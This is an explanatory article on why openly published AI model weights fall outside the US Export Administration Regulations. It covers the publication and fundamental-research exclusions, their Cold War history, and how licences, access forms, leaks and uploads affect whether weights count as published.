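# Why openly published AI model weights fall outside US export controls

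## What do US export controls govern, and what does it mean to fall outside them?

United States export controls are federal rules that restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries and to foreign nationals. Civilian products that also have military or security uses, from machine tools to advanced computer chips, come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Because the EAR cover software and technology, they can cover an artificial intelligence (AI) model, but they exclude software and technology that the owner has published. A company's private model is therefore subject to the regulations until the company publishes it, for example by posting it on a public website where anyone can download it for free.

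Such a company posts a file of *model weights*, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and cannot run without. A model is *open-weight* if anyone may download its weights, and *closed-weight* if the developer keeps them private.

### Who controls exports, and what counts as one

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three departments divide the work. The Treasury runs economic sanctions against countries, companies and individuals. The State Department licenses weapons exports. Commerce, through BIS, oversees "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that could also serve a military, a terrorist group, a weapons programme or a police force.

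The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) summarises the agency's powers. BIS may regulate exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It may also list foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, and restrict exports to those persons or for those uses. BIS may take any other step necessary to carry out the Act that no other law forbids, and it may issue rules under the Act in final form without first asking for public comment.

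Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets out how much of this authority BIS has used. It defines "export" more broadly than ordinary speech does. Shipping a crate abroad is an export, and so is e-mailing a file abroad or carrying it out of the country on a laptop. An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS calls the release a *deemed export* and treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads a controlled design at a desk in California, that counts as an export to Brazil under the EAR. A release can also happen in conversation.

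The deemed export rule has a gap that may matter for AI. It covers a program's source code, which people write and read, but not its object code, which a machine runs.

### The order of questions

An exporter works through the EAR in a fixed order:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Does an entry on the list of controlled items cover it?
3. Does the destination, the user or the use require a licence?
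4. If so, does a licence exception apply?

An item is *subject to the EAR* if the regulations cover it. Such an item may not need a licence, and BIS warns exporters not to confuse the two. Apart from the exclusions, the regulations cover everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. They also cover some foreign-made products. For example, a foreign product is generally covered if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations.

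The other route is a *foreign direct product rule*, which covers products based on how they were made. A chip from a factory in Taiwan may contain no American parts and never pass through an American port. But it is subject to the EAR if the factory's essential machines are the product of specified American technology, and the chip and its destination (or its buyer) match the terms of the rule. Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on what the chip is and where it is going.

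The Commerce Control List sets out the controlled items. Each entry has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips. In ECCN 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99. Exporters of EAR99 items may still face restrictions because, as Cremean notes, controls on particular users and uses apply to unlisted items of US origin.

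A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the facts of the sale, such as the destination, the user and the use. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. This requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company with its headquarters in the United States and the parties meet certain reporting conditions. But wherever the chips are going, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large volumes of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

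Even where the rules require a licence, the exporter may not have to apply for one. A *licence exception* is a standing permission in the EAR to make a certain kind of export if stated conditions are met.

### Why being outside the EAR is stronger than having an exception

An item exported under a licence exception is still subject to the EAR, even though, like an item outside the EAR, it can leave without an application to BIS. The exporter has to meet the exception's conditions, and BIS keeps jurisdiction over the item after it arrives, so a later shipment to a third country raises the same questions again. BIS can also withdraw an exception, as it did in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule deleted a number of licence exceptions and kept one for the manufacture of advanced computing items.

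None of this can happen to an item that is not subject to the EAR, because questions about destination, user and use arise only for items inside the regulations. BIS tells exporters that if neither their item nor their activity is subject to the EAR, they have no obligations under it and need not read the rest of the regulations.

The words "nor their activity" matter because BIS regulates some conduct of US persons directly, wherever they are, including certain activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. An American who helped a foreign missile programme adapt a published model could fall under that rule even if the model itself could be exported freely. An item outside the EAR may also still be restricted by another agency's rules, such as the Treasury's sanctions.

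BIS also states in Part 734 that the part describes how far the agency has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. The boundary around published material is therefore set by regulation, which leaves open whether Congress or the Constitution would let BIS move it.

### Downloading weights and using a hosted model

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. They fit in a file, and a person with that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or train it further for a new purpose. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them.

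Most people instead use AI through *hosted access*. They type a request into a website or an app, and the provider's computers run the model and send back an answer. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can keep records, refuse requests or close the user's account.

US export law has long treated downloads and remote use differently, at least for ordinary software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Making software available for download outside the United States counts as an export. But BIS has held in several advisory opinions that no export occurs when a company runs software on an American server and lets foreigners use it remotely, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS took a similar view of rented computing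 power in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows this position considerably for data centres with advanced chips, though Wiley does not read it as a complete reversal.

It is now less certain that the same reasoning protects hosted AI models. In June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed-weight models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off hosted access to both models worldwide. Commerce has since lifted the restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

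### One file, first private and then posted

Suppose a developer in California has trained a model, keeps the weights on its own servers, and wants to send a copy to a partner company in France.

The file is in the United States and the developer has not published it, so it is subject to the EAR. No entry on the Commerce Control List is written for model weights, so the file is EAR99 unless an entry written for something else describes it. France is under no embargo, the partner is an ordinary company, and the purpose is commercial, so the developer needs no licence and therefore no licence exception.

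The developer may well need a licence if the copy is instead going to a country under a broad US embargo. The same is true if the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and organisations that face special licence requirements, or if the developer knows that the recipient will use the model in a weapons programme. BIS can also require a licence by sending a company an *is-informed letter*, a notice that it needs one for a stated export. The regulations also apply to the French partner. If it sends the file on to Singapore, it is re-exporting an item of US origin and has to go through the same questions.

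It is harder to say whether a developer makes a deemed export when it gives the file, in its own office, to a foreign engineer on its staff. It does if weights are technology, as BIS classed them in 2025, but not if they are more like object code. The distinction will seldom matter for an EAR99 file, but under a strict control on weights it would affect every laboratory with foreign staff.

Next, the developer posts the same file on a public website without restricting who may download it or pass it on. The file is now published under section 734.7 of the EAR and is therefore not subject to the EAR, so the inquiry ends at the first question. The French partner can forward its copy to Singapore, and a company on the Entity List can download the file, without needing anything from BIS. The developer doesn't need a licence exception either, because there is no licence requirement.

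Publishing a model's weights takes only those weights outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The developer's unpublished training software, its chips, and the weights of any later model it keeps private remain subject to the EAR.

If a French company had trained the model in France, its private weights would normally have been outside the EAR from the start, unless they contained enough controlled American content or fell under a foreign direct product rule. For a time the EAR included such a rule for weights. It covered weights that matched ECCN 4E091 and were produced in foreign data centres using specified American chips.

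### The position in December 2026

ECCN 4E091 no longer exists. BIS created it in January 2025 to cover the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, as part of the broader diffusion rule. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that the entry for model weights was among the parts removed. Copies of the EAR from before 19 November 2026, including the official August text, still contain the foreign direct product rule for weights, but that rule applies to nothing without the entry.

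In practice, export controls treat private and published weights more alike today than the legal categories suggest. A developer can send private weights to most of the world without a licence. The publication exclusion matters in the remaining cases, which involve embargoed countries, listed companies, dangerous uses, or orders to a single company like the one Anthropic received. It would matter much more if BIS wrote a new entry for weights, which the agency could do without public comment. The entry would immediately control private weights that met its description, but it would not cover published weights unless BIS also changed part 734.

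The government currently puts most of its effort into controlling hardware, as Cremean had already found in 2025, and the November rule continues that approach. A Chinese company may download an American open-weight model without asking permission. But if it rents advanced American chips in a third country's data centre to run the model on a large scale, the new rule applies. The data centre's operator needs a licence to serve the company above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of chip capacity), except for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

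## Why does US export law leave published work and basic research alone?

The EAR excludes published technology and software (the *publication exclusion*). Section 734.8 also excludes the products of research that the researchers intend to publish (the *fundamental research exclusion*). Defenders of the two exclusions have relied on three arguments. The first is that controlling what everyone can already obtain achieves nothing. The second is that open exchange strengthens American science, and with it the economy and the armed forces. The third is that a rule making people get a licence before they publish is open to challenge under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. Defenders used all three in the early 1980s, in a dispute over how much the Soviet Union was gaining from American science.

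### The dispute over scientific communication

Export controls had long dealt mainly with products. In 1976, a Defense Department task force led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, recommended that the government focus less on products and more on know-how, the practical knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979 (Wallerstein, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, 1982).

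Know-how passes between people, so officials began to look at conferences and laboratories. In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society learned that it would need an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a meeting on bubble memory, a type of computer storage. That December the director of a Defense Department programme on very fast chips suggested that export rules might apply to unclassified research results. The largest clash came in August 1982, at a symposium of optical engineers in San Diego. With less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department told many researchers they could not present their work, and the symposium lost more than 150 of its 626 papers.

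The heads of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California had already protested to three cabinet secretaries in February 1981, in a letter reproduced in the National Academies' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982). They wrote that the government's new reading of the rules barred professors from lecturing on a controlled subject with foreign students in the room. They said the only realistic way to contain the chip research was to classify it, which they thought would be self-defeating.

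### What the Justice Department advised

Government lawyers had doubts of their own. In July 1981 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, reviewed two sets of draft rules on the export of *technical data*, the term then in use for controlled information. The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) deals with the State Department's rules on weapons. In it the Office separated three situations:

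- **An American helps a foreign firm to acquire technology under a contract.** The government may require a licence. The Office relied on a 1978 appeals court decision about Edler Industries, an aerospace company that had sent technical data to a French firm after the State Department refused it a licence. Information that changes hands in such a deal is part of conduct the government may regulate, much like the advice one bank robber gives another.
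- **An American releases technical data to promote a sale.** Courts would probably accept a licence requirement here too, because advertising has weaker protection.
- **An American with no tie to any foreign enterprise spreads technical data, knowing that someone abroad might use it to make weapons.** The government generally may not require a licence.

Ordinary publication falls in the third situation. A licence requirement in that situation is a *prior restraint*, a government bar on speech before it takes place, and courts presume prior restraints are invalid.

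Four weeks later the Office applied the same analysis to the EAR. The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) concerns a Commerce draft that exempted basic research but required a licence to export the results of applied research. The Office doubted that the line between the two was clear enough to support such a rule. It did not believe a court would require a professor to get a licence before teaching foreign students just because the material might help someone overhaul certain computer chips. It warned that the draft had so many unconstitutional applications that a court might strike down all of it.

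The Office left Commerce two options. Commerce could keep requiring licences, but only for exports very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary technical data with direct military uses. Or it could drop the licence requirement and punish people afterwards if they knew or intended that their exports would harm national security. The Office thought the second option could cover far more conduct.

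The Office's advice was not a court ruling, and it assumed full constitutional protection for scientific speech partly because no court had held otherwise. Still, the advice gave the government a strong practical reason not to restrict publication, since losing a single case could have meant losing the rest of its technical data rules.

### What the Corson panel found about leaks

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation then sponsored an outside study by a panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel examined where American technology was leaking from, how universities work, which controls existed, and the benefits and drawbacks of those controls. The National Academies published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982.

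Senior officials had argued forcefully for tighter control. The National Academies panel quoted one of them, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Lawrence Brady, who compared Soviet collection in the West to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security, but it saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused such a loss.

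Six panel members with the highest security clearances questioned intelligence officials about this. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported one senior official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70 per cent of the acquisitions of militarily useful technology from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and a very small share from exchanges of scientists and students. According to the press report *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, some of the defence secretary's advisers had been telling him the opposite about the universities.

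The evidence is weaker than the main finding suggests. Deutch and colleagues conceded that the intelligence agencies had not focused on open communication, and that tracing a lost technology to a particular piece of Soviet hardware would be very hard. The official's estimate also combines open publications with legal purchases, so it cannot show that publications mattered little. The Soviet Union evidently valued publications, since it had perhaps 100,000 people sorting and distributing unclassified technical material from the West and Japan. The finding supports leaving seminars and exchange visits alone better than it supports the claim that publication was harmless.

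### What the panel recommended

The panel proposed that university research, basic or applied, should be free of all restrictions unless it involved a technology that met four conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
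3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Few fields would meet all four criteria. Monoclonal antibody research was moving fast but promised no significant military advance. The science of aerodynamic design was changing slowly, although it had obvious military uses. Parts of microelectronics were the panel's main example of a field that might qualify.

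Even there, the panel did not want the government to apply the EAR to university research that the government funded. It preferred that the government classify the work if it would soon lead to military products, and otherwise make a written agreement with the university. Such an agreement might give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but no power to order them. The panel also recommended exempting unclassified information from licensing if it was already available inside the United States.

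The National Academies panel argued mainly for what it called "security by accomplishment". A country that publishes freely gets its errors corrected by the best critics in the world, and its scientists build on the newest results. If the government restricts a field, good researchers and students go elsewhere. The panel's best example was the transistor. Free circulation of information about it in the early 1950s stimulated the whole electronics industry and gave the United States a long lead.

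This is only one favourable example, and the panel complained that federal agencies had not collected the data needed for a measurement. Its strategy was also risky. Openness helps rivals too, so the strategy works only if American industry turns new ideas into products faster than they do. The panel believed that it did. It mentioned the counterargument that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and might therefore use new ideas sooner, but had not been able to investigate it.

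### The problem of first publication

The argument that controls would be futile looks simpler. The National Academies panel pointed out that there is no practical way to stop an American publication from circulating abroad. The EAR already exempted published data for this reason, and the panel wanted to extend the exemption to lectures, seminars and similar channels.

The argument that controls would be futile is hard to answer for material that is already public, but the exclusion also covers the act of first publishing it. In *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls*, guidance printed in the 2011 edition of the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A scientist could therefore send an unpublished manuscript on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence. A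 control would not be futile at that point, because nobody abroad has the paper yet, so the exclusion has to be justified there by the argument about scientific strength or the one about free speech.

The panel gave three reasons for accepting this danger. Companies rarely release valuable research to their competitors. The government pays for most research with near-term military uses, so it can classify the work or write restrictions into the contract. And researchers who know of a genuine security concern would probably respond to it.

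### Classification becomes the tool for federally funded research

The report did not end the dispute. The National Academies later listed courses and conferences that organisers had closed to foreigners in 1983 and 1984. President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

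The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily restricted. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government is to classify it. Before awarding a grant, an agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must review its grants periodically afterward. If it does not classify the research, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

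That last phrase limits the directive, since export controls also rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. The directive is also only a presidential policy, and it covers only federally funded research. But it has lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, written after the 2001 attacks, still describes classification as the federal means of limiting fundamental research results.

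Commerce put the same principle into the EAR. In the late 1980s, *General license GTDA; technical data available to all destinations* allowed anyone to export information that was public or about to become public, and information from fundamental research. The regulations still covered this information, but later versions excluded it and extended the principle beyond federal grants. By 2011, Bureau of Industry and Security guidance treated research in a company's laboratory as fundamental if the researchers were free to publish it and intended to.

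### Similar rules in other laws

Other countries make similar exceptions. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of more than 40 governments that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security copies changes to the dual-use list into its Commerce Control List, as it did in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016). Notes to the Wassenaar list exempt "basic scientific research", as well as technology and software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone who has them may pass them on, subject to copyright. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation repeats these notes in its control list.

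The US exclusions are broader in two ways. The US definition of fundamental research includes applied research, whereas Wassenaar's "basic scientific research" means work that mainly seeks new knowledge rather than a practical result. The US rules also exclude the material from the regulations entirely, while the Wassenaar and EU notes only limit what a list of controlled items covers.

American sanctions law goes further, protecting published material by statute. The Treasury's sanctions rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and in 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using that Act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 essay on the order to Anthropic, describes the publication exclusion as a parallel protection but notes that the EAR have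 no equivalent of the amendment. The amendment does not apply to ECRA, the statute behind the EAR, so published material is protected from BIS's controls by BIS's own regulation rather than by an Act of Congress.

ECRA does contain a weaker form of two of the old arguments. Cremean explains that before controlling an emerging technology, BIS must consider whether foreigners are developing it too, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. But BIS only has to weigh these factors. From them, Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

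### Do the reasons apply to model weights?

The Corson panel distinguished scientific results from production "recipes", the practical steps that turn a principle into a product. It thought published results rarely had direct military uses, but the recipes needed protection. Recipes were hard to pass on in writing, so a visitor usually had to work beside a research team for a long time to learn them. On this view, a scientific paper gives readers knowledge, but they still need skill, equipment and time to make anything with it.

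Weights remove most of those steps. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, weights combined with the model's architecture (the design of its network) are the complete working model. The developer may have spent an enormous sum on training, but the recipient needs only enough computing power to run the result. In a 1981 footnote, the Department of Justice suggested that the danger of helping a foreign enterprise comes from the technical capacity the help creates, whatever the enterprise currently intends to do with it. The Department was discussing contracts, not publication, and called the point arguable. But posting weights transfers capacity much more directly than publishing a paper does.

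The argument from futility is therefore weaker for unreleased weights than for an unpublished paper, though it applies fully to weights already online, since nobody can recall the copies. The National Academies panel observed that once one country proves a technology feasible, others can confidently start their own programmes, so secrecy about ideas seldom lasts. It added that putting a theory into practice is much harder. A rival that knows a model exists still has to obtain the chips and data and train its own, so a developer can meaningfully delay rivals by keeping its weights private, unless comparable weights are available elsewhere.

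The argument from scientific strength applies in part to model weights. Outside researchers can test a downloadable model, find its faults and build on it, which is the kind of criticism the panel valued. But they can learn little from the weights about how the developer collected its data or trained the model. They learn that from papers and code, which the government could leave uncontrolled even if it restricted weights. The free speech argument depends on whether weights are speech, which courts have not settled.

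The panel's reasons for tolerating first publication apply least well to open model weights. Companies that post their weights are deliberately giving away valuable research. If a company trains a model with its own money, the government has no grant or contract in which to write a restriction, and the 1985 directive does not apply. The National Academies panel had already remarked in 1982 that classification and contract terms might no longer be enough in fields where private companies paid for research with both civilian and military uses.

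The panel wrote its four conditions for university research, but they are also a useful test for model weights. AI meets the first condition, because it develops rapidly and moves quickly into use, and arguably the second, because it has many civilian and military uses. The third and fourth depend on the model. If a foreign laboratory has already released something as good, the model fails the fourth condition and there is little reason to control it. A model well ahead of anything available abroad, with clear military value, could meet all four. The panel's 1980s reasoning therefore gives good support for leaving most open weights uncontrolled, but much less for exempting the world's most capable model when its developer first releases it.

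## When do model weights count as published or as fundamental research?

The publication exclusion in section 734.7 of the EAR applies the same test to all models, however capable they are. The test depends on who can get the weights and whether those people may pass them on. Section 734.8 has a separate test for research, which matters most while the weights are still private.

BIS wrote the main wording of both tests in a June 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It also issued questions and answers about the rule under the same title (2016). The answers cover scientific papers, conferences and laboratories, so applying them to AI models requires reasoning by analogy.

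### The words of the definition

The current wording is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Technology or software is published if it is unclassified and has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". (Two further paragraphs keep some encryption software and gun-making files under the EAR even when they are public.)

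Information is *unclassified* unless the government has classified it under the executive order on national security secrets, as BIS explains. A company does not classify its weights by marking them "confidential." A model that a contractor trained on secret data for an intelligence agency might well be classified, in which case posting it online would not make it "published" under the EAR.

The phrase *technology or software* does not cover physical goods. BIS refused two commenters' request to extend the research exclusion to commodities because the policy behind that exclusion applies only to technology and software. A hard drive containing published weights is therefore still subject to the EAR, although the file on it is not.

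The exclusion for published material covers weights whether they are technology or software. The government also could not bring published weights back under the EAR by arguing that they are some other kind of information. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in a note to Part 734 that information that does not meet its definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, apart from the rules on foreign boycotts.

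BIS made the standard for *made available to the public* easy to meet. One commenter on the draft rule called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time online. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that technology or software published as the section provides is not subject to the EAR.

Price used to matter more in deciding whether information counted as published. In guidance printed in 2011, BIS considered a consulting firm that sold chip-manufacturing manuals for about $15,000 each, when publishing one might cost $500. The manuals were subject to the EAR because their price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The present definition has no price cap and mentions information that people "purchase", but BIS said in 2016 that it kept the scope of the old one. If a developer sold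 its weights to anyone at a high price and let buyers pass them on, it would have the better argument from the text that the weights were published, but that argument might not succeed.

### Five ways to publish

The definition lists five routes. The words "such as" introduce them, so they are examples, and other ways of publishing may count too.

1. **Subscriptions** that any individual can obtain or buy without restriction. A website that charged a monthly fee for downloads could qualify if anyone could join.
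2. **Libraries and other public collections** from which the public can obtain documents, "tangible or intangible". An open online repository of models arguably fits. Location can decide the matter: BIS treats a doctoral thesis as unpublished if the university holds a copy but readers cannot readily get it from the library.
3. **Unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or exhibition** that the interested public can generally attend. Organisers may choose attendees for their scientific competence, and may charge a fee that reflects the cost of the event. If they forbid all note-taking, the event is not open. A talk about a model publishes what the speaker tells the audience, which will seldom include the weights.
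4. **Public dissemination in any form**, including posting on internet sites available to the public. Nearly every open-weight release takes this route.
5. **Submission for publication.** A researcher may send unpublished material to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or people doing fundamental research, in the United States or abroad, if the researcher intends it to become public once accepted.

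The submission route is the only one that covers a private transfer. The material may be a manuscript, a computer-readable dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", which can reasonably be read to include weights. But the sender must intend to publish the material sent. If a laboratory sends a reviewer in Zurich both a paper and the weights but plans to publish only the paper, the route covers only the paper.

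### Which licences restrict further dissemination?

Most doubts about open-weight models concern the requirement that people be free to pass the material on. The law firm WilmerHale, describing the 2025 controls in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, expected many open-weight models to count as published "depending on the terms of their license". BIS has settled part of the question by treating neither copyright nor ordinary ownership of the physical medium, such as a library's ownership of its books, as a restriction on further dissemination.

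A permissive licence does not stop model weights from counting as published. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone use, copy, change, sell and share the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai used it for its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to Lawfare. The exclusion for published material matters even for a foreign model, because the EAR cover every item in the United States unless an exclusion applies. If an American company downloads GLM-5.2 to a server in Texas and then sends a copy to a customer overseas, the copy is outside the EAR because Z.ai published the weights.

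Weights released under community licences are harder to classify. The best-known examples are Meta's licences for its Llama models, which Meta describes as permissive "along with certain restrictions". The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires anyone who redistributes the model to include an attribution notice, and anyone who uses it to build and distribute another AI model to begin that model's name with "Llama". An accompanying policy forbids uses such as terrorism and human trafficking. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, concluded in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta's terms don't meet that definition because they limit commercial use by some users and rule out certain purposes.

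OSI's conclusion does not decide the export question, because section 734.7 requires only freedom to pass the material on, not the freedom to use it for any purpose that open source requires. A ban on using a model for fraud does not stop anyone from sharing copies, and rules about names and notices would make little sense unless people could redistribute the model. The better view is therefore that an ordinary Llama release is published.

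A cautious lawyer could still object that a condition on redistribution restricts it. The natural reply is that the licence only grants permission under copyright, and BIS disregards copyright. But whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a machine computes them. If it does not, the licence binds people only as a contract, and BIS's answer about copyright does not mention contracts.

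*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that Meta's licences require users to comply with applicable law, including trade compliance laws. This clause only repeats duties that the law already imposes, and the EAR impose none on an item outside them, so the clause does not add a ban on sharing the model with embargoed countries. Sanctions or other laws might still apply.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 also withhold rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Such a release may still count as published, because the definition requires availability to "the public", which need not mean everyone, and a copyright owner that refuses a licence is only exercising its copyright. But the subscription route requires that "any individual" be able to obtain the information, and a release that excludes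 everyone based in the European Union fits that description poorly.

The argument that the weights are not published would be much stronger if a licence forbade recipients to pass them to people in named countries, because that would directly restrict dissemination. A developer that tries to keep its weights out of China by contract may therefore leave them subject to the EAR, even though letting anyone have them would take them outside it.

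### Approval forms, partners and leaks

Many developers require users to fill in a form before downloading model weights. If everyone who gives a name and e-mail address gets access, the weights are still available to the public. BIS takes a similar position on libraries that control entry to prevent theft or protect readers.

It is less clear whether weights count as published if the developer reviews each application and rejects some. A developer that admits only qualified researchers could cite the conference rule, which lets organisers select attendees for their competence. However, BIS wrote that rule for gatherings with limited seats, and a website has no such limit. A developer that rejects applicants because of their nationality has an even weaker case. If the licence allows redistribution, the application form may soon stop mattering, because anyone can get the weights once an approved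 user posts an open copy.

Weights that a developer shares only with selected partners are not published, no matter how many partners there are, so each copy sent abroad is an export. A confidentiality agreement makes it even clearer that the weights are unpublished.

Leaked weights are the least settled case. If an employee copied a company's private weights and posted them on a public forum, one could argue that they were published as soon as anyone could download them, because the definition does not specify who must make the material available. But in its 2011 guidance on electronic bulletin boards, BIS assumed that the uploader was the information's "owner or originator". When a commenter on the 2015 draft noted that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner, BIS agreed and added only that other laws and regulations deal with such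 cases.

That reply leaves open whether a stranger who later forwards the leaked file abroad is exporting an item subject to the EAR. BIS was clearer about the original theft. Under its 2016 rule, the hacker who takes technology from a database causes the release, not the unwitting victim. So the company would not usually be responsible for the thief's export, but it could not safely treat its own copies as published.

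A developer who is unsure whether its licence allows the weights to count as published can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for advice. This gives limited protection because BIS warns in Part 734 that nobody may rely on its advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR. Rewriting the licence to allow free redistribution would be safer.

### Does the upload itself need a licence?

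Private weights are subject to the EAR, and the definition of "published" uses the past tense, covering material that "has been" made available. An upload may send the file to a server abroad before the weights become public, or at the same moment. On a strict reading, the upload would then be an export of unpublished weights, and the developer would need a licence whenever the EAR required one for that export.

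In its older guidance, BIS stated that the EAR do not cover technology made public by the transaction in question. It applied the same principle in its 2016 answers, again to a paper sent to a publisher abroad.

In another answer, BIS told a scientist at a government-owned research centre, whose results do not qualify as fundamental research, to get a licence or use an exception before sharing the results with foreigners, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public". So even material outside the research exclusion can be published without a licence. When a commenter on the 2015 draft observed that the definition seemed to let people release technology from the EAR simply by publishing it, BIS did not dispute this.

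A developer therefore needs no export licence to post its weights publicly. This position is well supported, but it relies partly on answers that BIS could rewrite without amending section 734.7. BIS wrote those answers with research papers in mind, and Part 734 calls them illustrative.

Transfers shortly before the release need more care. A hosting site that receives the file to put it online is much like the foreign publisher in BIS's example. A foreign cloud company that gets the weights two weeks early to prepare its own paid service looks more like a selected partner. The developer should treat that early copy as an ordinary export and check its destination and recipient. Publishing the weights later would not excuse a private export that had needed a licence, because the weights were subject to the EAR when the developer sent them.

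### The stricter rule for weapons

The State Department controls weapons and their technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). If a model's weights fell under the ITAR, for example because a contractor had trained the model specifically to guide a missile, the publication exclusion in the EAR would not exempt them.

The ITAR have their own exclusion, for information in the *public domain*. The text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, lists bookstores, libraries, patents and conferences among the ways information can enter the public domain. The closest match to posting a file online is general public release, but that route applies only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". Under the EAR, the owner decides whether to publish. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same words about approval,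 so this difference is long-standing.

The ITAR are also narrower in two ways that matter for researchers. Their provision for conferences covers only those held in the United States, whereas BIS says the country makes no difference. Their definition of fundamental research covers work at accredited institutions of higher learning, while the EAR also cover research in companies. In 2015, BIS and the State Department proposed to align many of their definitions more closely. Eleven commenters complained that the two drafts still treated review before publication differently, and the State Department postponed its changes on fundamental research.

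### How the research exclusion works

Developers often want to share weights before they publish them, perhaps with a collaborator in Germany or a foreign student down the corridor. The fundamental research exclusion can put that sharing outside the EAR as well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) also prints section 734.8, which contains two tests:

- The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, of a kind whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.
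- The particular technology or software must arise during the research or result from it, and the researchers must intend to publish it. They meet this condition to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction.

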